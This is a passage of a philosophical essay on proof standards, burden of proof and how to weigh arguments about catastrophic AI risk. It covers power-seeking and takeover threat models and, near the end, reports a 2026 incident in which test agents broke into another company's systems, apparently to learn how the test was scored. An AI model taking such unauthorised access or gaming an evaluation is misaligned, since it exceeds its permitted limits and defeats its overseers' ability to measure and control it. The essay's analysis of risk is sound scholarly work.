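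The second reason is weak, because a standard could be correct even if no argument for it could meet it. Very low standards also pass this test too easily, since a standard by which every argument succeeds is met by any argument in its favor.

The requirement of knowledge also fits badly with the lowest standard. Someone with one ticket in a large lottery doesn't seem to know before the draw that she will lose, although it is almost certain. So it is hard to see how an argument could give anyone knowledge of its conclusion by making it only slightly more likely than not. Hanna could avoid this difficulty by dropping the requirement. An argument that makes a claim 0.6 probable shows that the claim is more probable than its negation, which may be all its author wanted to show.

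The choice of standard affects van Inwagen's reply to the argument from evil. His free will defence depends on libertarianism, the view that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 13.7% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards libertarianism, while 71.3% accepted or leaned towards views that conflict with it. Hanna does not claim that these figures refute libertarianism, and notes that many respondents only leaned towards their answers. But if enough ideal listeners concluded that libertarianism was probably false, the defence might leave them with a reasonable doubt about the argument from evil without preventing that argument from meeting a lower standard.

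Hanna requires an argument to convince only "enough of the audience" because ideal listeners may have different intuitions about a premise. Van Inwagen assumes that they will all respond alike, as they must if uniqueness is true and they share all their evidence. If permissivism is true, they may respond differently even with the same evidence. Suppose, then, that an ideal audience includes people with every rational starting point, not just neutral ones. Belief is reasonable if at least one of them believes the conclusion at the end. Denial is irrational if none of them denies the conclusion, and suspending judgement is irrational too if they all believe it. How many people the speaker must convince therefore depends on which of these claims the speaker is trying to establish.

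### Proof standards in the Carneades model

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built models of debate that let the user choose the standard of evidence. Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Douglas Walton describe one in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (2007). It represents a debate as a network of statements and arguments for or against them. Users can rank the arguments by strength and choose a proof standard for each statement.

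An argument applies if all its premises hold. A statement is acceptable if the arguments that apply to it satisfy its proof standard. Since a disputed premise may have its own pro and con arguments, the model assesses those first and works towards the main conclusion. It does not allow loops, so a statement can never help to support itself. The authors define three standards:

- *Scintilla of evidence*: at least one pro argument applies.
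- *Best argument*: some pro argument applies and is stronger than every con argument that applies.
- *Dialectical validity*: at least one pro argument applies and no con argument does.

Suppose a doctor's pro argument for the diagnosis that a patient has an infection is that the blood test was positive, and her colleague's con argument is that the scan was normal. They agree about both results, so both arguments apply, and they agree that the blood test is the stronger evidence. The diagnosis is acceptable by the best-argument standard, but it fails the standard of dialectical validity because a con argument applies, even though it is weaker.

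The doctor can meet the stricter standard by removing her colleague's argument. In the model, arguments can have exceptions, such as "unless the infection is at an early stage". If she shows that any infection would be at an early stage, the normal scan no longer counts against her diagnosis, which is then acceptable by both standards.

The diagnosis and its negation were both acceptable from the start by the scintilla standard, because each had an argument in its favour. That standard is too weak to show that either belief is rational. A statement and its negation can never both be acceptable by the best-argument standard, so that standard is closer to a comparison between rivals.

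The best-argument standard compares single arguments and does not add them up. Three independent positive tests can together justify a belief that none of them would justify alone, but by this standard three weak pro arguments lose to one con argument that is stronger than each of them. The user has to combine the three into a single argument to give them their full weight. In later work, Gordon and Walton used numerical weights to model the legal standards. For clear and convincing evidence, the strongest pro argument must reach a minimum weight and outweigh the strongest con argument by a set margin.

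### The burden of proof

The Carneades model can also assign the burden of proof for each premise to one side or the other. The person who uses an ordinary premise has to support it, unless the other side accepts it. An assumption holds until someone questions it. An exception makes no difference until someone shows that it applies. The doctor therefore has to show that the infection would be at an early stage, although the scan is her colleague's evidence. If he claims that the laboratory mislabelled the blood sample, he has to show that it did.

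In court, the law assigns the burden of proof. A prosecutor has to prove the charge, but in many legal systems a defendant who claims self-defence has to produce some evidence for the claim before the prosecutor needs to disprove it. Lawyers call the defendant's task a *burden of production* and the prosecutor's a *burden of persuasion*. A side with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence as a whole does not meet the standard. Reasons for assigning a burden to one side include how bad each possible mistake would be and which side can more easily obtain the evidence.

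Philosophers have no judge to assign the burden of proof. They often say that whoever makes a claim has to support it, but this does not help when both sides make claims. Suppose a doctor claims that a patient has an infection, and her colleague claims that the patient does not. Both of them have a claim to support. If he had said only that she had not established her diagnosis, the burden would be hers alone.

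Antony Flew argued in *The Presumption of Atheism* (1972) that theists have the burden of proof, much as prosecutors do. He used "atheist" for anyone who does not believe in God, including people who suspend judgement. Under Flew's presumption, we should not believe in God if theists fail to meet their burden, but the presumption gives us no reason to believe that there is no God.

In van Inwagen's debate, the burden falls on whoever is trying to convert the audience of agnostics. While Atheist presents the argument from evil, Theist only has to stop the agnostics from accepting it. If Theist then argues that God exists, he takes on the burden. If both fail to convert the agnostics, they remain agnostic. Fischer and Tognazzini note that a speaker who addresses neutral listeners may have a different burden from one who has to satisfy a committed opponent.

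How often both sides fail depends on the standard. Suppose clear and convincing evidence requires a credence of 0.75 and proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires 0.95.

| Standard | Credence in p that establishes p | Credence in p that establishes not-p | Credence in p that establishes neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | exactly 0.5 |
| Clear and convincing | at least 0.75 | at most 0.25 | between 0.25 and 0.75 |
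| Beyond a reasonable doubt | at least 0.95 | at most 0.05 | between 0.05 and 0.95 |

Under the lowest standard of proof, who has the burden matters only when the evidence is exactly balanced. Under the highest, it matters whenever the probability of p is between 0.05 and 0.95. For example, two people who apply the highest standard may agree that the evidence makes p 0.8 probable but disagree about who has the burden, so that one accepts p because nobody has disproved it and the other rejects p because nobody has proved it.

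When neither side meets its burden, people may still need to act on one of the two positions. A court acquits a defendant if the evidence makes his guilt only 0.8 probable, but the jurors can rationally believe that he probably did it. Likewise, a hospital may have a rule that doctors treat patients as uninfected until someone proves otherwise. If one doctor cannot prove that there is an infection and her colleague cannot prove that there is none, they follow the rule and treat the patient as uninfected, but they should still record the infection as "not established".

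## What an argument about catastrophic risk has to show

A hospital can choose its rule for treating infections that haven't been confirmed by asking which mistake would do more harm. When one mistake would be catastrophic, people may have good reason to act long before anyone has established that the catastrophe will happen.

Suppose an engineer warns a town that its dam may burst this winter. The mayor can deny that it will burst, deny that the chance is more than negligible, or accept that the chance is real but deny that it justifies spending money on the dam.

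### Three things a sceptic can deny

The engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that the dam will burst. The mayor disagrees with her if he thinks the chance is one in a million, or if he accepts her figure but thinks the town should do nothing about it. He doesn't disagree with her just by saying that the dam will hold, since she also thinks it very probably will.

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell complains that when other philosophers confidently dismiss the risk from AI, he usually can't tell which of these two things they mean. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), a survey hostile to most of the views it covers, distinguishes "denialists", who dismiss the dangers of AI, from "skeptics", who accept that AI could do harm but question how much. It also describes denialists as thinking that the benefits of AI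 far outweigh the risks, but someone can think that and still believe the risks are considerable.

A simple calculation shows why the size of the probability can matter even if the catastrophe probably won't happen. Write p for the probability of the catastrophe, L for the loss it would cause, C for the cost of a precaution, and e for the share of the risk that the precaution removes. On average, the precaution saves p × e × L, so it is worth its cost if

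p > C / (e × L).

The table gives the probability above which a precaution that costs 1 is worth buying.

| Share of the risk removed | If the loss is 1,000 | If the loss is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| A tenth | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| A hundredth | 0.1 | 0.001 |

If reinforcing the dam costs 1 million and a burst would cost 1,000 million, a 2% chance of a burst means an average loss of 20 million. The town should pay for the work even if it removes only a tenth of the risk, but not if it removes only a hundredth. So the mayor can be right that the dam will hold and still be wrong to leave it as it is. He can also accept the engineer's 2% and rationally refuse to pay, if he has good reason to think the work would barely reduce the risk.

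To show that refusing to pay for the work is irrational, the engineer has to show that even the lowest probability the evidence permits is above the threshold. Suppose the evidence permits anything from 0.005 to 0.2. If the work removes the whole risk, the threshold is 0.001, and nobody can rationally refuse. If it removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 0.01, so a mayor who puts the probability at 0.005 may refuse, while one who puts it at 0.2 should pay. If belief again requires a probability of 0.9, then to show that denying the dam will burst is irrational, the engineer would have to show that the lowest permitted probability is above 0.1, which is a hundred times the first threshold.

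### What the stakes change

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it, and that commentators on AI often forget this. He mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and discuss the harm that AI does today.

Price compares the editors with the NASA officials who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. The seals failed and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the figure at about one in 100. A launch with a one in 100 chance of catastrophic failure will probably succeed, but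 few people would think the risk too small to discuss.

Price also quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. The stakes change what the staff should do at a given probability of a heart attack, but not the probability itself.

Some philosophers think that the stakes also affect what it is rational to believe, a view known as pragmatic encroachment. On this view, a mayor with a credence of 0.98 that the dam will hold might rationally believe that it will hold when he is only chatting about it, but not when he is deciding whether to evacuate the valley. His credence is the same in both cases, but the decision raises the credence he needs for belief, perhaps to 0.999. The same higher threshold applies to believing that the dam will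 burst. Philosophers dispute the view, but an argument for taking precautions does not depend on it.

Price's principle takes into account the size of the disaster but not what we would lose by avoiding it, and this matters when he suggests how safe AI should be. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and offers this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. If a serious accident kills 200 people, a risk to eight billion people would have to be about 2.5 in a quadrillion to cause as few deaths on average as a single flight. Nobody could show that a new technology was that safe. Whether we should give up the technology depends on what we would lose by doing so.

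He is right that someone who wants to set the risk aside needs to be extremely confident that it is tiny, and that the editors gave no grounds for such confidence. But the fact that even a small probability would be enough to take the risk seriously is not evidence that the probability is that high. The engineer still has to give some reason to think that the dam is weak.

### Where Pascal's mugging sets in

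In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to torture a billion people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, so he raises the number of victims. He can make L as large as he likes, which pushes the threshold C / (e × L) towards zero. By this calculation, you should eventually hand over the wallet.

Price replies that this has little to do with AI, because the probabilities that worried experts give are far from tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give a reply in *Probing the Improbable* that also covers tiny probabilities. They consider the worry that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Since there is no plausible way for this to happen, they say, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Similarly, if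 the mugger seems no more likely to torture people if you refuse than if you pay, his threat gives you no reason to pay.

There is no exact probability at which reasonable caution turns into a Pascal's mugging. An argument starts to look like one when its force comes entirely from the size of the loss and nobody can say how the proposed action would make the loss less likely. A 1% risk is too large to raise this worry, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any one year.

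A sceptic can reply that a 1% probability is as easy to invent as a billion victims. In the comments on Chappell's post, a defender of his argument accepts that people could say any imaginable technology might arrive soon. He thinks AI is different because several of the world's largest and most innovative companies are trying to build it, and a Nobel laureate in the field thinks they may succeed. This evidence doesn't determine the probability, but the mugger has nothing similar to offer.

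### An argument for safety

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. To justify switching it on, the physicists who built it had to show that nobody could rationally give this catastrophe more than a minute probability. It would not have been enough to show that the catastrophe would probably not happen, or that it was reasonable to think the machine safe.

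Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, rely mainly on cosmic rays, which are particles from space that strike the Earth at very high speeds. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with energies at least equivalent to those of LHC collisions have hit the Earth since it formed. The equivalent of the LHC's whole programme has therefore already happened about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun, without destroying either.

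The comparison isn't perfect, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight out of the Earth, while one made in the LHC might be slow enough to stay. The physicists therefore gave several further arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed:

1. Physicists expect any such black hole to decay almost immediately.
2. If it did not decay, it would probably carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would then have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, and would have suffered for it by now if they were dangerous.
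3. If it neither decayed nor carried a charge, very dense stars would still have stopped the ones made there, and those stars have survived.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), on how a court should deal with such a dispute, describes a difficulty with the third argument. Neutron stars, the densest candidates, have strong magnetic fields that could slow incoming cosmic rays enough to make their collisions weaker than the LHC's. So the physicists had to rely on eight white dwarf stars with a suitable mass, magnetic field and age.

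Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was no conceivable danger. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. If the physics is right, the danger may well be that small. But it is hard to be that confident that the physics is right, or that nobody has made a mistake in applying it.

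### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues put this point in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A).

This total-probability formula exposed the gap in Plantinga's case against historical evidence. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound.

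Suppose a report argues that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is only a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the probability of the catastrophe is one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to her probability for the catastrophe, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. Her total should be just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

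Ord and colleagues give some evidence that one in 1,000 is not a pessimistic figure. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. An earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the case for its safety. That case relied on the Earth's survival so far, but any observers would find that their own planet had survived, even if planets were often destroyed in this way. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

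If the LHC may cause no more than 1,000 deaths on average, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the formula's second term must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if there is only a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

It does not seem so bold. A flaw in the argument would not make the catastrophe likely. The LHC would still have to be able to make black holes, which it cannot do on Einstein's theory, and those black holes would have to last, stay in the Earth and grow quickly. The Tegmark and Bostrom case supports this, since correcting the flaw revealed no danger. The formula shows that a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ cannot be anyone's actual credence, but not that the true figure was too high to justify running the machine.

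Ord and colleagues note that their own argument may also be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the formula gives about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the report's estimate.

The same correction lowers the estimate when an argument makes catastrophe nearly certain. Suppose catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 if the argument is sound and 0.2 if it is flawed. A 20% chance of a flaw then lowers the overall probability to about 0.83. An estimate near 0.1 hardly changes unless the chance of a flaw is large. So doubts about an argument weaken it most when its author claims near-certainty either way.

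### What the arguments about AI claim

The best-known arguments about AI support very different conclusions. Chappell calls his the Basic Argument for AI Safety, and he keeps it as modest as he can. It has four premises:

1. People will sooner or later develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human being. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years.
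2. We cannot be confident that humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves gradually, people may slowly lose power to it.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance of developing, within ten years, a technology that we cannot be confident of surviving is such a risk.

He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions. He is trying to show that it is unreasonable to dismiss a catastrophe confidently, not that one is likely. In the terms used for the dam, this is a claim about the lowest probability that is reasonable given the evidence.

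The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance that it kills everyone. If "we cannot be confident" means at least a one in ten chance of not surviving, the lowest reasonable probability of catastrophe within the period is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. That is enough to justify funding research, since nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be far more than 1,000 times worse than the cost of the research. It may not be enough to justify giving up advanced AI altogether. Chappell leaves open what form the response should take, and says he is addressing people who think AI safety is not worth discussing at all.

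Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues in six steps that AI may cause an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do.
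2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.
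6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplied them to get about 5%, which he called highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. If the six probabilities were equal, a small increase in each, from about 0.61 to about 0.68, would double the result from 5% to 10%.

Joe Carlsmith, who made one of the most influential arguments for concern about AI, thought in 2021 that there was a 95% chance that this catastrophe would not happen by 2070. If denying a claim means having a credence of at most 0.1 in it, he denied that the catastrophe would happen by then. So a critic who says only that it probably won't happen isn't disagreeing with him. He says his main hope is to help people debate the arguments, not to persuade them of a number.

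Some readers thought Carlsmith was too optimistic. In the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, one of them objected that 95% was very high confidence that there would be no disaster. Another complaint was that his method commits the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith replied in the same discussion that this was a real danger, but that someone who refuses to divide a claim into steps may overlook how many things have to be true for it to hold. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises.

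A shorter argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use it to list the ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming so powerful (a technical plateau), or people might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying us (alignment), or we might reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of doing so (oversight).

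They raise a difficulty for each story. Even if superintelligence is impossible, millions of AI systems with human-level abilities might be dangerous. A ban would have to hold worldwide, even though each country would gain by breaking it. AI systems may compete with us for resources. And developers who make their systems safer tend to use the extra safety to build more powerful ones.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so one multiplies their chances of failure to get the chance of destruction. The table gives some of the paper's examples. Each story's figure is its chance of success if the earlier ones have failed.

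| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Someone who favours alignment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6561 |

The strong optimist puts the chance of survival at 0.9999 and the pessimist puts it at 0.3439, so the optimist considers survival about three times as likely as the pessimist does. Cappelen and colleagues say 6,561 times as likely, but that figure is how many times as likely the pessimist considers destruction.

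They conclude that the risk is at least about 5%, and that anyone who wants to rule out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in the survival stories. The second claim is more convincing than the first, so their argument is much stronger against someone who thinks the risk negligible than against someone who puts it at 2%. A person who gives each story a 53% chance already gets a total risk below 5%, and 60% each, which isn't strong optimism, gives about 2.6%. To get down to one in 10,000, however, she needs about 90% for every story, and the difficulties raised for these stories make that hard to defend.

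They also say their approach makes sceptics explain how humanity will survive, instead of just criticising stories about how it will be destroyed. The arithmetic is the same either way, since a survival story denies a premise in an argument for catastrophe. Their 5% is not comparable with Carlsmith's, because they consider the next few thousand years and count a drastic fall in population or a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction.

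Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are nearly certain that everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and so cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. In their view, a superintelligence with almost any goals other than the intended ones would have little use for people and would be able to get rid of them.

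| Argument | What has the probability | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chappell | Superintelligence arrives | at least 0.01 | five years |
| Carlsmith | AI systems permanently disempower humanity | about 0.05, later above 0.1 | until 2070 |
| Cappelen and colleagues | AI destroys humanity, in their broad sense | at least 0.05 | a few thousand years |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | nearly 1 | none given |

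Yudkowsky and Soares have the hardest task of the four, because near-certainty leaves little room for doubt about their premises. Critics can seriously weaken such a case by making one premise doubtful. But a critic who lowers the probability of catastrophe from 0.99 to 0.3 has refuted only the claim to near-certainty, and almost anyone would still want to reduce the remaining risk.

### Objections to the probability

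One commenter on Chappell's post thinks that even 1% is too high. He argues that superintelligence might arrive in any of many decades, so the probability for any given decade should start far below 1%, and he sees almost no evidence to raise it. He points out that people were already discussing machine intelligence in the 1840s, after Charles Babbage had designed a mechanical computer. Progress seemed very fast at the time, but the first general-purpose electronic computer did not appear until 1945.

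Chappell replies that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has just made progress that surprised almost everyone and some experts think superintelligence may come soon. He adds that people in the 1840s could reasonably have allowed a small chance of continued rapid progress while thinking it 99% likely that they would soon meet an obstacle. Another commenter suggests starting with a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. Cutting that fivefold to be cautious about the next decade still leaves 0.5%, which is less than Chappell's 1% but high enough to justify some precautions.

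The sceptic also says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A claim that something has a small chance of happening requires much less evidence than a claim that it will probably happen. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.001 that superintelligence will arrive this decade. To raise this to 0.9, she needs evidence about 9,000 times as likely if it will arrive as if it won't. To raise it to 0.01, she needs evidence only about ten times as likely. Surprising progress and expert opinion might well be strong enough for 0.01, but they are nowhere near strong enough for 0.9.

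The sceptic objects to relying on experts, since we should judge arguments and not reputations. A defender of Chappell answers that our judgement of arguments is fallible, so we should give some weight to the possibility that capable people who disagree with us are right. A third commenter replies that far more academics believe in Hinduism than expect human-level AI soon, and that many groups of clever people have believed strange things. The defender says that human-level AI, unlike the supernatural, conflicts with no known law of nature, but he admits it is hard to say how much to defer to the forecasters. Their opinions seem to be enough evidence to make extreme confidence unreasonable, but not enough to settle whether the figure should be 1% or 20%.

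The third commenter also complains that such estimates are unfalsifiable. If ten years pass without human-level AI, someone who gave it 2% and someone who gave it 0.002% can both claim they were right. The complaint is nearly correct, since ten years without human-level AI is only about 1.02 times as likely on the second estimate as on the first. But it applies equally to the sceptic's tiny figure, so it is no reason to prefer that figure.

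The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this worry in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident by counting past accidents, and astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from an asteroid. Neither method works for human extinction through AI. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check how well they judge such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of this risk.

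Price answers that risk managers nearly always have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reply to someone who thinks we may ignore the risk because we have no reliable number for it. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not draw that conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend measures that make society more resilient and would help whether or not the risk is high, and they oppose drastic restrictions that only a high estimate could justify. The lack of a reliable estimate is a reason against policies that would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were 20% but harmful if it were 1%.

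The philosopher David Thorstad criticises one argument for this probability. Many people expect AI systems to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, and some researchers have tried to prove this mathematically. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad replies that an agent need not pursue everything that would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support Carlsmith's conclusion, a theorem would have to show that many kinds of intelligent agent would seek so much power that humanity would be permanently disempowered.

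Thorstad argues that the theorems fall short of this in several ways. Some prove only that agents will keep their options open or avoid being switched off. The theorems often use a very simple model of learning to describe an AI system clever enough to defeat humanity. They assume little about the system's designers, although what matters is what the system will do given the choices designers actually make. Some of the dangers they identify have easy technical solutions. They also tend to consider agents with little moral understanding or motivation, although existing systems reproduce many human moral judgements.

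If Thorstad is right, nobody can use these theorems to set a high lower bound on the probability of Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the theorems for near-certainty, but Thorstad does not claim that the premises are improbable. Chappell can accept everything in the paper, since he needs only the premise that we cannot be confident of surviving.

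### Objections to acting

The first commenter says AI safety would be a poor cause even if the risk were 1%. The commenter argues that it isn't neglected, because companies, universities and governments already work on it, and that the work achieves nothing, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not yet exist. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, similarly compares the work to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

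In the cost calculation, this objection concerns e, the fraction of the risk that a precaution removes. At a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 1,000, a precaution costing 1 breaks even if it removes a tenth of the risk, and wastes money if it removes less. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that researchers have published a good deal on AI safety, and that current systems give them something to study. The second point is stronger, because the number of papers doesn't show that any of them reduces the risk. Chappell admits that he doesn't know enough about the research to judge it. Even if he can't defend it, he still has some argument for finding out whether any precaution would work, which usually costs less than taking one.

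A precaution can also do harm. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technique stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system destroys humanity. The example shows that we cannot assume e is positive just because a measure is called a safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that we should let accidents happen.

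Other sceptics say it is too early to worry, and often compare the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are already spending huge sums on more capable AI. They add that making AI safe may take longer than making it powerful, so a distant danger can still need early work. Some researchers expect AI to fail in smaller ways before it fails catastrophically, which would give people time to learn. This is plausible for some dangers, but it depends on whether the small failures resemble the large one and whether developers fix the cause instead of just the symptom.

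The most common complaint in the media may be that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI already does, such as misinformation and loss of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set this out as an argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, allows companies to steer the debate towards the future, and encourages politicians to focus legislation on the future too. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

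Swoboda and colleagues doubt the causal claims. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the more likely cause is the success of ChatGPT, which also made people worry more about existential risk. They add that more investment could help with both present and future harms. They also examine the claims that the real danger lies in human failings and that people will have many chances to intervene before a disaster.

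If the distraction argument is sound, discussing the risk of catastrophe takes attention away from other problems. That loss belongs in C, but it does not make a catastrophe less likely. If 1% of the public's attention goes to extinction and would otherwise have gone to privacy, someone still has to compare that loss with the risk. The argument can therefore support spending less on AI safety, but not the conclusion that the danger is imaginary.

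One could also deny that the loss would be so great. Thorstad mentions philosophers who hold that a future without humanity would not be a catastrophe, for instance because creating happy people does not make the world better. This view lowers the stakes much more for the distant future than for people alive today, most of whom would still object to dying.

### What the evidence of 2026 bears on

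*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that researchers can investigate separately. Two of these claims are that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that some of those systems will seek power. Evidence from 2026 bears much more on the earlier steps in the argument than on the later ones.

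His first premise now looks more probable than it did in 2021. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that one system succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. This result also weakens the low-prior objection, since a decade in which AI can do such tasks is not typical. But it does not show that progress will continue until AI reaches superintelligence.

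The third and fourth premises have some new support as well. METR investigated an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents made by OpenAI, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another and nobody had told them to do it. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. An agent that breaks into a company to do well on a test has pursued access its developers did not intend it to have, which is some evidence for ordinary goal pursuit in Thorstad's sense. But this behavior falls far short of seeking permanent control over humanity or causing a trillion dollars of damage.

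Both sides can also cite the incident on whether people will intervene in time, because the developers failed to contain their agents but found out and responded. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model that did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. Carlsmith's third premise concerns systems that look attractive enough to deploy despite such faults, but OpenAI held this model back.

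The events of 2026 provide little evidence about the fifth premise, that power-seeking would spread until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power. Whether that premise is true depends on how a far more capable system would behave, and on how well people and other AI systems could resist it. The sixth premise depends partly on what makes a future valuable, which no test of an AI system can settle.

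## What happened when arguments about AI risk were put to sceptics

No current test can settle whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, so people who disagree about it mostly have to argue. In several studies since 2022, researchers have presented the arguments to sceptics or to the general public and recorded their beliefs before and after.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. They estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasoning, and could win money by persuading one another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*,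 the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups closer to agreement.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100, from any cause, a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

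Some participants blamed the format. One usually waited more than a week for comments on a forecast, and by then had forgotten the details. Another couldn't remember learning much from an argument in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. So the tournament didn't show whether better conversations would have changed more minds.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to get better conversations about AI risk through an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how FRI recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The table gives the median for each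 group.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
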